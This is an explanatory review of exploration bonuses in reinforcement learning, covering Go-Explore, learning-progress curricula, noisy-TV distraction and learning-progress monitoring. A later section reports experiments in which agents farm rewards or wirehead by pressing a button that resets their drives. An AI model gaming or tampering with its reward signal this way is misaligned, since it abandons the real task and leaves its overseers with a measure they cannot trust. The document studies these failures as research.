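Ecoffet and colleagues looked for derailment in a simulated robot arm that earned the task reward only when it put an object on a particular shelf. They trained one agent with an added bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times it had reached a given combination of gripper position and contact with the object. This agent never earned the task reward. In all 20 runs they examined, it discovered how to touch the object and how to close both grippers around it, but in 18 of them its count for grasping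 was at most a tenth of its count for touching.

Grasping often carried one of the highest bonuses available, so the agent had a strong incentive to repeat it. Ecoffet and colleagues take its failure to do so as evidence of derailment. But grasping is hard to learn, and an arm that had not yet mastered it could produce similar counts even without random actions.

### Go-Explore

Go-Explore deals with both problems by recording where the agent has been and by separating the return from the exploration. The basic version runs in a simulator:

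1. The system keeps an archive of the states it has reached, beginning with the starting state. It groups similar states into cells, for example by shrinking each Atari image to a tiny greyscale picture. For each cell, it stores the best sequence of actions it has found for getting there.
2. It picks a cell at random, favouring those it has visited less. One version gives each cell a weight of 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of exploration runs that visited it.
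3. It returns to that cell without exploring on the way, by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
4. It explores from there, mostly with random actions, for 100 steps in the Atari games and 30 with the robot arm.
5. It adds new cells to the archive and updates the stored sequence for an old cell if it has found a shorter or higher-scoring one.

The weight in step 2 is almost the same as a count-based bonus, but here it determines where the agent goes next, and the agent doesn't need any reward along the way. After exploration, a neural network learns from the best action sequences how to perform the task under varying conditions, since an exact sequence of moves can fail after a small change.

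A household robot can't restore the kitchen to an earlier state, so Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that learns to travel back, using the cells on the stored route as waypoints. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each waypoint and 3 for the last, and these rewards don't shrink with repetition. If the agent gets stuck, the system gradually makes its actions more random until it moves on.

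The table shows average scores for both versions on two difficult Atari games. The versions with game knowledge base their cells on information such as the character's room and position.

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 11,618 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore that travels back, with game knowledge | 97,728 | 20,093 |

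Within 20 million simulation frames, Go-Explore found a way for the robot arm to reach each of the four shelves. The second stage then produced a reliable policy in 198 of 200 runs. The agent with the count-based bonus found no solution after 50 times as many frames.

Ecoffet and colleagues hypothesize that earlier agents failed because of detachment and derailment, but these scores don't show how much each contributed. Go-Explore's basic version differs from the earlier agents in its archive, its cells, its use of saved simulator states and the way it trains the final policy. Restoring a saved state prevents both problems at once, and it also removes the need to learn the route to that state. The version that travels back works without restoring states, but it benefits from game knowledge and extra training on its own successful attempts.

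The robot arm is a closer comparison because both agents used the same cells, but its evidence concerns derailment rather than detachment. To test detachment directly, researchers could follow an agent that had reached an unexplored area and see whether it stopped going there while the bonus remained. They could then restore only its memory of the route and check whether it went back.

The archive could also cause trouble in a house. If the robot gets into the study even once, the study becomes a cell in the archive. Ecoffet and colleagues never let a cell's weight fall to zero, so the robot would eventually choose the study again unless the designer excluded it.

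### Exploring after arrival

In *First Go, then Post-Explore*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022) isolated one part of the method, the exploration after an agent reaches its goal. Their agents repeatedly chose a place they had already visited and tried to reach it. On arrival, one version stopped, while an otherwise identical version took a fixed number of random actions before the episode ended.

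Yang and colleagues compared an agent that stopped on arriving with one that then explored. They used three MiniGrid worlds and two simulated control tasks, one with a robot arm and one with a point moving through a U-shaped maze. After training, they turned exploration off to measure how well each agent could reach places throughout the environment. The agent that explored after arriving did better in all five environments, even though the comparison counted its extra steps. After 200,000 steps in a four-room world, the agent that stopped had mostly stayed near the starting room, while the other had visited three rooms extensively and begun to enter the fourth.

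In the two control tasks, the benefit appeared only in the middle of training. At first the agents couldn't reach their chosen places, so they couldn't explore from there. By the end, both versions had discovered the whole space.

These results support the "explore" half of Go-Explore. They provide little evidence about detachment, because both versions stored the places they had visited and were trained to return to them.

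### Returning because of forgetting

With a learning-progress signal, forgetting can instead bring the agent back, because relearning counts as progress.

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, built this into a simulated robot arm with two cubes. The arm had four skills to learn: reaching a point, pushing a cube, picking a cube up and placing it, and stacking one cube on the other. The system measured learning progress (LP) as the recent change in the agent's success rate on each skill. It chose skill i for practice with this probability:

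p_i = ε/N + (1 − ε)|LP_i| / Σ|LP_j|

N is the number of skills, ε is the share of choices made at random, and the sum covers all the skills. The vertical bars mean that a decline counts as much as an improvement of the same size. Suppose a household robot has four skills and ε is 0.2. If the success rate of every skill changes by 0.02, each gets 25% of the practice. If towel folding then drops by 0.2 while the others still change by 0.02, its share rises to about 67%.

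For this to work, the agent must detect a decline even in a skill it has stopped practising. CURIOUS therefore spends about a tenth of its episodes testing the agent on randomly chosen skills.

In one run, the arm's success at picking and placing dropped after about 80,000 episodes, apparently because training on other skills had interfered with it. The measured learning progress for that skill rose, and the agent practised it more. Colas and colleagues couldn't trigger forgetting on demand, so they used a sensor fault for a controlled test. Partway through training, they shifted the arm's perception of one cube, which ruined its ability to push that cube. Over ten runs of each kind, agents guided by learning progress took an average of 43,000 episodes to regain 95% of their earlier overall performance, compared with 78,000 for agents that chose skills at random.

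The fault shows that the agent can respond to a sudden loss of skill. It is less certain how well the method handles ordinary forgetting, which may be slower and affect several skills. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that their moving averages react late, so the agent may keep practising something it has already mastered.

Whether an agent returns to a task depends partly on whether the system choosing its tasks counts declines in performance as well as improvements. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021) trained agents to obtain items in Minecraft. When the system chose items only by improvement, the number the agent could obtain repeatedly dropped sharply and recovered. For example, practice at finding saplings kept the agent on the surface, where it got better at obtaining other items too. The system then chose those items more often, and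 the agent forgot how to obtain items underground. Counting declines as well would have increased underground practice as soon as performance there began to fall.

*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) likewise found that using the size of a change, regardless of direction, improved almost all the task-selection methods it compared. The disadvantage is that chance variation also counts as change, as it did for the unreliable object in Blaes and colleagues' arena.

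### Could an agent gain by letting a skill decay?

If relearning earns a reward, an agent might do better by forgetting a skill and learning it again than by maintaining it. Suppose a robot's success rate at folding towels falls from 90% to 40% through neglect, then returns to 90%. Its total reward, ignoring the discount, depends on what counts as progress:

| What the reward counts | Decline | Recovery | Total |
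|---|---|---|---|
| Gains minus losses | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gains only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any change, up or down | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Gains over the previous best | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first rule, a discount would make the cycle a net loss, because the decline comes before the recovery. *RetroAgent* (2026) uses a version of the last rule for an agent built on a language model. The agent gets intrinsic reward only when an attempt gets further than its best earlier performance on the same task. Relearning a lost skill should therefore earn no intrinsic reward until the agent beats its old record, but this also means the agent has no intrinsic incentive to recover the skill.

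The two middle rules do reward the cycle, but to exploit this, the part of an agent that chooses activities would have to maximise future learning progress and discover that neglecting a skill now leads to more reward later. CURIOUS instead selects skills according to recent progress, without planning ahead. The part that moves the arm receives a reward of 0 for reaching its goal and −1 otherwise. Because this reward doesn't include learning progress, failing never increases it.

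The closest evidence that agents deliberately let skills decay is the Minecraft cycles, in which the agent repeatedly lost and regained skills when only gains counted. But the explanation given is an accidental feedback loop between related items, so deliberate decay remains a conjecture. A test could train two planners with networks that forget, rewarding one for all gains and the other only for gains over its previous best. If the first learned to neglect its skills for longer than the second before returning to them, that would suggest the decay was deliberate.

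## Why does it get stuck on noise?

In the earlier examples, the agent left an activity because its bonus had faded. A prediction-error bonus doesn't fade if the outcome is random, so the agent may never leave.

A prediction-error bonus rewards an agent for wrong predictions, whether the errors come from a lack of knowledge or from randomness in the environment. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. More experience can remove only epistemic uncertainty, so the agent can keep earning the bonus from randomness.

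### A switch and two coins

Suppose the household robot finds a switch that always turns on a lamp, a bent coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and a fair coin. At first it gives each outcome a probability of 50%. After n tries of an object, it gives an outcome that has occurred k times a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). Its bonus for each try is −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

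The table shows the average bonus for the next try, in bits, assuming the first ten tosses of each coin gave eight heads for the bent coin and five for the fair one.

| | First try | After 10 tries | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Bent coin | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Fair coin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average bonus is the sum of two parts:

average bonus = randomness of the outcome + extra surprise from an imperfect forecast

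For the bent coin, these start at 0.72 and 0.28. Ten tosses reduce the 0.28 to about 0.01, but the 0.72 remains however long the robot plays. The robot's forecast for the fair coin was right from the start, so it has nothing to learn there, yet this coin gives the largest bonuses in the long run. All three give the same bonus on the first try, so the size of a single bonus doesn't show how much the robot could learn.

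In the earlier example, the robot left the cellar once its bonus had fallen to the 0.05 it could get by loading plates. The fair coin gives a bonus of β on every toss, so any β above 0.05 keeps the robot tossing indefinitely. If it then finds a fair die, it will switch to the die, because each throw yields log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

### A television in a maze

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran the noisy TV thought experiment as a real one. They had not seen the problem in the games they studied, so they built a simulated 3D maze to demonstrate it. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one furthest from the goal. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earned an extrinsic reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

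In the maze without a television, agents trained on the extrinsic reward alone never found the goal. With a prediction-error bonus added, they typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. The agents then learned far more slowly, although in some of the longer runs they still learned to reach the goal consistently.

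The paper doesn't explain these late successes. Perhaps the agent occasionally reached the goal by chance, and the reward there eventually outweighed the bonus from the television. The bonus was active throughout, and the curves show reward during training, so we can't tell from the experiment how such an agent would behave after deployment.

The television slowed learning with both versions of the bonus tested. Both predicted a compressed description of the next image instead of its pixels. One used a fixed random network to produce the description. The other learned to describe whatever helps identify the agent's last action, which should filter out things the agent can't affect, such as leaves blowing outside a window. That filter may have failed because the agent controlled the television. A change of picture reveals that the agent pressed the button, so including the picture in the description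 helps identify the action.

An orderly process can cause the same problem. A robot might keep earning the bonus for watching a washing machine run a fixed program if its network is too small to learn that program. Here too the bonus correctly measures prediction error, so the agent is not tampering with its reward signal.

### When every image is new

The prediction targets in random network distillation are deterministic, but each frame of static is an image the predictor has never trained on, so the novelty bonus can stay high.

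*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulated maze where the agent had to find a red box but could watch static at any time, wherever it was. An agent trained with no intrinsic reward scored about 0.85 out of 1. Agents trained with random network distillation, or with a bonus based on disagreement among several models, scored lower.

Le and colleagues improved random network distillation by about 25%, to roughly 0.9, by adding a memory of past surprises. A second network learns to reconstruct the prediction errors, and the agent earns a bonus only for errors that this network reconstructs badly. Errors from static have no pattern, but the network can learn to copy them from input to output, so they then earn little bonus. In a maze designed to distract curious agents, the gain over having no bonus at all was small.

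*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using a grid of 30 by 30 cells. In one half, each cell always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the other, every visit produced a new random pattern. The agent started at the boundary and explored for 35,000 steps. The test was how well its model then predicted the learnable half. A model that predicted grey for every pixel would have an error of about 7.07.

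| What the agent earned a bonus for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Unfamiliar images (random network distillation) | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells (count-based) | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Unfamiliar positions (random network distillation) | 2.22 |
| Error above an estimated noise floor | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise floor | 1.74 |

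With the prediction-error bonus, the agent spent almost all its time in the random half after the first few thousand steps, and its model was no better than one that always predicts grey. Random network distillation failed when it measured the novelty of images but worked fairly well when it measured the novelty of positions, because the grid has only 900 positions. A designer can therefore avoid some noisy TVs by choosing what counts as new. This is harder for a robot with a camera, which has no predefined list of positions.

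Surprisingly, rewarding learning progress did worse than moving at random. Random movement does well here because the grid has no walls and a wandering agent easily reaches the learnable half. But the learning-progress reward was also unreliable. It compares the model's error on an observation before and after one training update on that same observation, and Bhaskara and Wang blame the high variance of a single comparison. An update on a burst of static also moves the model slightly closer to that burst, so the reward can be positive even though the model will predict the next burst no better.

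Their own method trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much error will remain once the model has learned all it can. The agent earns only the excess:

r_int = current error − estimated remaining error

For a random cell, both terms soon approach 7.07 and the reward approaches zero. By step 400, the critic's estimate for random cells was within 5% of the true value. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 70.9% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 42.6% for random movement and 95.3% for an agent given the true noise floor. Bhaskara and Wang have tested this only on the small grid.

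### Learning Progress Monitoring

Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), the method introduced in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measures progress without testing the model on an observation it has just trained on. It uses two networks:

1. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action.
2. When the observation arrives, the system calculates the logarithm of the mean squared prediction error, written ε.
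3. An error model, g, estimates what ε would have been on average for the previous version of the dynamics model in the same situation.
4. The agent earns the difference between the old error and the new one.
5. After a fixed number of steps, both networks update. The error model trains on a queue of recent errors, and the agent gets no intrinsic reward until that queue is full.

r_int = g(observation, action) − ε

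Suppose the household robot's mean squared error on towels has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2 since the last version of its model. The reward is ln 0.4 − ln 0.2, or about 0.69. If its error on television static has stayed at 0.4, the reward is zero. Because of the logarithm, a fall from 0.04 to 0.02 also earns 0.69, so the robot still has a reason to keep improving a skill it has nearly mastered.

The system could store the old model and run it again. The argument for using the error model instead is that an average is more dependable than a single comparison. In a single comparison, the old model may do better by luck, which produces a negative reward even though the agent has learned something. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* includes a proof that the averaged reward is at least a constant times the information gain and that, under further conditions, it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The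 proof assumes a simple form of random noise. It also gives only a lower limit on the reward, so an activity with less information gain could still earn a larger reward.

In the first test, the agent made no choices. An image of a handwritten 0 always led to the same image, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's rewards for both reached zero after about 150 training steps. An earlier method, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps and temporarily gave higher rewards for the random images.

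The next tests measured how widely agents explored during training while the bonus was active. One used a simulated car on a hilly track and divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins. The noisy version gave the agent an extra control that froze the car and replaced its sensor readings with random numbers. The table shows the percentage of bins visited, averaged over five runs.

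| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Episodic novelty, by travel time between states | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Episodic novelty, by another learned distance | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on what the agent controls | 90.9% | 12.8% |

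LPM lost the least when noise was present, but four of the other bonuses beat it without noise. Its lead under noise is also uncertain, because its results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points.

Results were similar in a 3D maze. LPM explored the most when a wall showed random pixels and when standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Without noise, it explored slightly less than the method that judges novelty by travel time. On three Atari games, each tested with and without noise, LPM scored highest in four of the six cases. The bonus that scored highest on Space Invaders without noise scored zero when noise was added.

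LPM also earned points on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed at least twice as many. LPM's reward gradually fell as the agent exhausted the familiar rooms, then rose sharply when it entered a new region, as a designer would want. But the results as a whole suggest that using LPM means giving up some exploration in quiet environments in exchange for protection in noisy ones.

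### An alarm and a display

In these experiments, an agent could fail because of a poor bonus or poor training. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett exclude poor training in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* by asking what an agent would do if it maximised its intrinsic reward perfectly.

Their example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent's first action permanently chooses between two modes:

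- **Inspection** tells the agent whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display off.
- **Play** doesn't answer that question but keeps the display on. The display shows digits, which the agent can choose with its buttons, in random colours.

The agent already knows the rule that governs the display, so it has nothing to learn from the colours. If the alarm rings, the agent will hear it in either mode.

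Viteri and colleagues compare inspection and play by the records they produce. Someone with a record from inspection could turn it into a convincing record from play by copying the alarm readings and making up the colours according to the known rule. Someone with a record from play can't do the reverse, because after any finite silence the alarm may be about to ring or may never ring, and they can only guess which. If the agent inspects with probability s, the worst-case error in reproducing the inspection record is (1 − s)/2, which is zero for an agent that always inspects and one half for an agent that never does.

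Three common rewards nevertheless favour play.

A count-based bonus rewards rare observations. After inspection, the display is off and the alarm is silent, so nearly every reading is the same. With a bonus of 1/√n, an agent that inspects can earn at most about 20.6 over 100 observations, while one that keeps the display on can earn about 30. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises this bonus skips inspection whenever the agent adds up rewards over 64 or more steps.

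A surprise bonus of −log₂ q gives the agent 1 bit each time the display shows a random colour, and nothing at those moments if the display is off. The agent prefers play at every discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so making it more patient doesn't help.

Empowerment rewards an agent for how much its actions can influence what it observes. In play mode, the agent can choose the digit, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment whenever the display updates, but after inspection its buttons do nothing.

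Rewards based on the agent's beliefs do better, but only under certain conditions. Viteri and colleagues study four such rewards, which measure how far an observation changes the probabilities the agent gives to the possible worlds. In the alarm example, the agent starts with a 50% probability that the alarm never rings, and halves the remaining probability for each further step of delay. Their other example has four unknown bits. The action FULL reveals all four at once, while PARTIAL reveals three, one at a time, and never the fourth.

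| Reward | Alarm, with discounting | Alarm, undiscounted total | Four bits, γ of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Inspect | All policies tie | FULL |
| Squared change in beliefs (Brier) | Inspect | All policies tie | FULL |
| Change in square roots of beliefs (Hellinger) | Inspect | Inspect | PARTIAL |
| Absolute change in beliefs | Inspect | Inspect | PARTIAL |

The ties occur because the agent will eventually hear any alarm that rings, and its remaining uncertainty shrinks towards zero during a long silence. Over unlimited time, the agent therefore collects 2 bits on average under every policy. With any discount, an early answer is worth more than a late one, so the agent inspects.

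The four-bit example shows a different fault in the absolute-change reward, which can favor updating beliefs in stages even when the agent learns less. Without discounting, it gives 1 for each bit that PARTIAL reveals, or 3 in total, but only 1.875 for the single large change that FULL produces. Information gain gives 4 bits for FULL and 3 for PARTIAL.

Viteri and colleagues prove that a policy that explores strictly better than another earns a higher undiscounted total under both information gain and the squared-change reward. This holds when the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each one a nonzero probability, so it doesn't cover the alarm, whose delay has infinitely many possible values. They also construct a score that works for any set of worlds, but no general algorithm can calculate it.

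All these theorems concern optimal policies. Viteri and colleagues trained no agents, and a trained agent might behave differently. It would probably try both modes during training, so its training data could contain the inspection answers even if its final policy skipped inspection. It might also fail to find the policy that maximises its reward. But for the count-based, surprise and empowerment rewards, better training would bring the agent closer to a policy that always chooses play, so it would not remove the fault.

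### Does rewarding progress solve the problem?

An accurate measure of learning progress solves the problem of pure noise. The harder cases are those where progress is invisible, endless or irrelevant to the task.

Learning can plateau for a long time before it suddenly improves, and errors sometimes rise before they fall. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, point out that a reward based on falling error is zero during a plateau and negative during a temporary rise in error. A difficult skill can then look just like noise, and an agent that has learned to ignore noise will abandon the skill too.

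The alternative from Blad and colleagues measures changes inside the network. It rewards examples that strongly affect weights that have recently been moving in a consistent direction. Random examples push the weights in inconsistent directions, so their effects largely cancel out. In a test with an image classifier, the share of random labels varied between groups of examples, from 0% to 75%. With this reward, the system practised all the groups about equally, while a prediction-error bonus favoured the noisiest. In a second test, where the system could learn every label, it concentrated on the groups that were improving fastest and postponed the slowest. It learned no faster overall than a system that practised everything equally.

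Progress can also continue forever, as with the drifting number in the bandit study by Linke and colleagues. For a household robot, the equivalent might be the arrangement of parked cars outside the window, which it can learn each morning but which changes by evening. Whether the robot keeps getting rewarded for this depends on how progress is measured. A reward that compares the old and new models on the same observation rewards the robot again for each new arrangement. LPM compares the old model's usual error with the new model's current error, so by its formula it should give almost no reward for a steady drift in which the error neither rises nor falls.

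Even an ideal learner can favour the wrong source of information. Compression progress, a theoretical relative of learning progress, rewards an agent for finding a shorter description of everything it has observed. Viteri and colleagues imagine two buttons, one that reveals an unknown fact about the world and one that produces a meaningless random bit. Every later observation repeats whichever bit came first, so the records from the two buttons look alike. A compressor with no information about which button is which must score them by the same rule, so the one that scores higher could be the useless one. An optimal policy can therefore press the wrong button, though the example doesn't show that every optimal policy would. The result could also change if the compressor had information about how the buttons worked.

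In the most ordinary case, the agent gets stuck on something that isn't random. If the television shows a language course instead of static, the household robot's predictions can improve for months. A learning-progress bonus will reward it for watching throughout that time, while measuring its progress correctly. Blad and colleagues observe that some of what a model learns may never be useful for its task. With an accurate progress bonus, the robot would soon leave static and return to the plates, but it could keep watching the course until there was nothing left to learn.

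## Can it earn the reward without doing the task?

A household robot that watches a language course all day is at least learning, which is what its bonus is for. But an agent can also collect rewards while achieving nothing, either by farming or by wireheading.

Farming means repeating an event in the world to collect its reward, without advancing the task. If the robot earns a point for each plate it loads, it could take a plate out of the dishwasher and load it again. Wireheading means tampering with the reward signal or its inputs. If the robot's novelty bonus depends on a stored count of visits, it could erase the count and be rewarded for every room as if it were new.

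A designer can stop the robot from redoing plates for more reward by rewarding each plate only once. A novelty bonus already gives some protection because it fades with repetition. Neither works against wireheading, since a robot that can erase its records can collect the same rewards again.

Another possible protection is a cap on the total reward, but Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, found that agents with a capped reward still failed at the task. The reasoning behind a cap is that if an agent can collect only a fixed amount from a signal, exploiting the signal shouldn't be worth giving up the task.

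### A reward for satisfying needs

The experiments used two MiniGrid tasks. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The extrinsic reward is close to 1 for a quick solution and falls to 0.1 for a solution at the time limit.

The intrinsic reward works like hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5 and grows by a small amount g at each step. A view that is new in this episode lowers the first need by 0.1. Picking up an object or opening a door reduces the matching need to zero. The system adds up the squares of the three needs to get the total drive, D, and pays the agent for reducing it:

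r_int = D before the step − D after it

At the start, D is 3 × 0.5², or 0.75. Picking up the key immediately reduces one need from 0.5 to zero, which earns a reward of about 0.25. Unlike a novelty bonus, this reward recovers from saturation because the needs grow back.

Metoyer then gave some of the agents a way to wirehead by changing MiniGrid's seventh action, which normally does nothing in these tasks, so that it set all three needs to zero. An agent that takes this action at the start of an episode gets the full 0.75 reward at once, although nothing has changed in the grid world.

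### Why the reward has a cap

Over an episode of T steps, the intrinsic rewards add up to:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Each middle term is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last terms remain (a telescoping sum). D can't be negative, so the total can't exceed D₀, which is 0.75.

Pressing the button repeatedly doesn't help. Suppose g is 1/160 and the agent presses at the first step, earning 0.75. Over the next ten steps, if nothing relieves the needs, each grows to 0.0625 and D rises to about 0.012. The agent loses that amount of reward as D rises and gets it back when it presses again. With discounting, this cycle is a slight net loss, because the loss comes before the gain that cancels it.

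An agent that never solves the task therefore gets at most 0.75, while one that solves it can get most of that plus the task reward. The shortest DoorKey solution typically takes 17 steps, so if the agent presses once at the start and then follows that solution, the task reward is still worth about 0.82 with a discount factor of 0.99. The total is about 1.5, twice the cap.

Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task. Where the agents had the button, the best solutions examined pressed it once or twice and had a discounted return of at least 1.46. At the fastest growth rate in the study, where agents had no button, the shortest route earned no more than the cap on 35 DoorKey layouts. On those layouts, the best solution usually dropped the key and picked it up again once, but it still reached the goal. Metoyer did these calculations after the experiments, and they assume an agent that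 can see the whole grid, whereas the real agents saw only a 7-by-7 square of cells.

### What the agents did

The agents trained for two million steps per run with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The intrinsic reward was active throughout training. A run counted as solved if the agent's success rate per episode averaged at least 90% over the last tenth of training.

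Some runs used normalisation, in which PPO takes each batch in turn and rescales its estimates of how much better or worse each action did than expected. The table shows how many of 20 runs solved the task. Slow growth means g = 1/160 and fast growth means g = 1/40.

| Task and setting | Without the reset button | With the reset button |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, slow growth, normalised | 20 | 1 |
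| DoorKey, slow growth, not normalised | 20 | 0 |
| DoorKey, fast growth, normalised | 11 | 1 |
| DoorKey, fast growth, not normalised | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor, slow growth, normalised | 20 | 0 |

In DoorKey, that makes 71 of 80 runs without the button and 2 of 80 with it.

In the four DoorKey settings with the button, the agents were acting almost at random rather than deliberately pressing the button instead of pursuing the goal. Policy entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices, and with seven actions it runs from 0 to about 1.95. The median in these settings was between 1.84 and 1.94. The agents got the key in most episodes (73% to 92%) but rarely opened the door (14% to 17%).

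Only the agents whose needs grew fast pressed the button more than a random agent would. An agent choosing evenly among seven actions would press on about 14% of steps. With slow growth, the agents pressed on 6% or 10% of steps, depending on normalisation, and with fast growth on 27% or 19%. They had adjusted their pressing to how fast their needs grew, but had learned little else.

Most of them had not learned the task and then dropped it, either. Of the 80 runs with the button, 77 reached the goal at some point but failed in the end. The success rate ever reached 10% and then fell by half or more in only seven of those 77. Metoyer had predicted a larger share and changed the paper's account when the prediction failed. The experiment is therefore evidence that an easy way to satisfy a reward can keep an agent from learning its task. It provides very little evidence about task switches, in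 which an agent leaves a task it knows how to do.

### Why the button did so much damage

Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that random behaviour already collects nearly all of the capped reward. The formula supports this when growth is slow. A policy that picks all seven actions equally often, and gets relief only from the button, would collect about 0.69 after discounting. The trained agents collected about 0.69 with normalisation and 0.71 without it. When growth is fast, the same policy would collect about 0.55, while the trained agents collected 0.70 to 0.72, so they had more to gain from learning when to press.

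Pressing the button also removes most of the reward that leads the agent towards the goal. Normally the agent earns about 0.25 for the key and a similar amount for the door, but once a press has emptied the needs, it earns almost nothing for either.

But losing the guidance can't be the whole explanation. With normalisation and the task reward alone, PPO solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs and KeyCorridor in all 20. The agents with the button did much worse, even though the task reward was the same, so something about the button must have interfered with learning from the goal.

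The proposed cause is the normalisation. The button gives small rewards often and the goal is rarely reached, so the small rewards may set the scale on which PPO weighs the occasional success. The data can't confirm or rule this out, because without normalisation PPO never solved DoorKey from the task reward alone. Metoyer also used only one setting for PPO's built-in incentive for varied actions, and that incentive could matter a lot for agents that ended up acting almost at random.

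### Charging for the button

In another experiment, the agent received a fixed penalty for each press. The table covers DoorKey with slow growth and normalisation, the only setting in which Metoyer varied the penalty.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
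| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

The agents that faced a penalty of 0.01 per press pressed about 27 times per episode, losing 0.27 in reward. If the penalty were 0.1, pressing that often would lose them 2.7, more than they could earn by solving the task.

Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would restore the task in only 3 of 20 runs, so the remedy worked better than expected. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, but no run tested a penalty between 0.01 and 0.1. Agents with the 0.1 penalty also learned more slowly than agents that had no button. A designer can penalize only tampering that they know about, and in this case the designer knew about the button because they had built it.

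### Farming the key

Agents without the button sometimes farmed by dropping the key and picking it up again. In DoorKey with normalisation, farming was more common when the needs grew faster. None of 20 runs ended in farming at a growth rate of 1/160, compared with 4 at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30.

Farming the reward by repeatedly picking up the key didn't work either, because it satisfied one need while the other two grew almost to their maximum. At a growth rate of 1/20, agents that did this had an intrinsic return between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode, and would have earned far more by opening the door.

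When the bonus had no cap and each event earned a fixed amount however often it happened, all 20 runs farmed, with about 297 pick-ups and an intrinsic return of 77 per episode. Solving the task earns at most 1 in extrinsic reward, so these agents had good reason to keep farming. The needs-based farmers, by contrast, had settled on behaviour that scored poorly even on the measure they were trained on.

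In KeyCorridor, agents farmed the reward early in training by picking up the key repeatedly, but later stopped. Across the 20 runs at the fastest growth rate, the typical run peaked at about 28 key pick-ups per episode. By the end of training, it picked up the key once or twice per episode and solved the task. Metoyer had expected 12 of the 20 runs to end up farming, but none did.

Making the needs grow added this risk without a clear benefit. In DoorKey, agents whose needs grew at 1/160 first solved the task after a median of about 312,000 steps, compared with 283,000 for agents whose needs didn't grow. Most of the help seems to have come from the one-time rewards that the designer chose by hand for the key and the door.

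### How far to trust these results

*Satisfied, Not Solving* is a single-author preprint that tests one learning algorithm, with nearly fixed settings, on two small simulated tasks. The main differences are far too large to be due to chance, but it is unclear whether they would appear with other algorithms or in larger environments.

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of experiments and, from the third round on, published a digital fingerprint of each prediction file. Readers can use the fingerprint to check that the released file is the one the paper refers to, but they can't verify when it was written because the times are self-reported. Of the 23 hypotheses, 9 were unsupported, and the paper lists them all. A software fault also kept the reward from registering door openings during the first training episode in each of 16 parallel copies of the environment. The fault's effect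 on learning is unknown, but it doesn't affect the proof of the cap.

### Can an agent manufacture something to learn?

A reward for learning seems harder to cheat, since the agent has to improve its model of the world to earn anything. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes a general version. The agent stores everything it has observed, and a compressor looks for shorter ways to describe that history. Whenever the compressor improves, the agent earns the number of bits saved:

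r_int = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

C is the number of bits needed to describe the history, and both compressors must compress the same data. Suppose the household robot has used 1,000 bits to record whether the kitchen light was on in each of the last 1,000 hours. It then discovers that the light follows a daily schedule, which lets it describe the whole record in 50 bits. It earns a reward of 950 for the discovery and nothing for looking at the same data again.

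In theory, this reward avoids both dark rooms and noisy TVs. Darkness is already easy to compress and random static never will be, so an agent can't make progress on either. Schmidhuber argues that the same drive explains much of science, art and humour, because all three involve finding a simpler pattern in something that seemed complicated.

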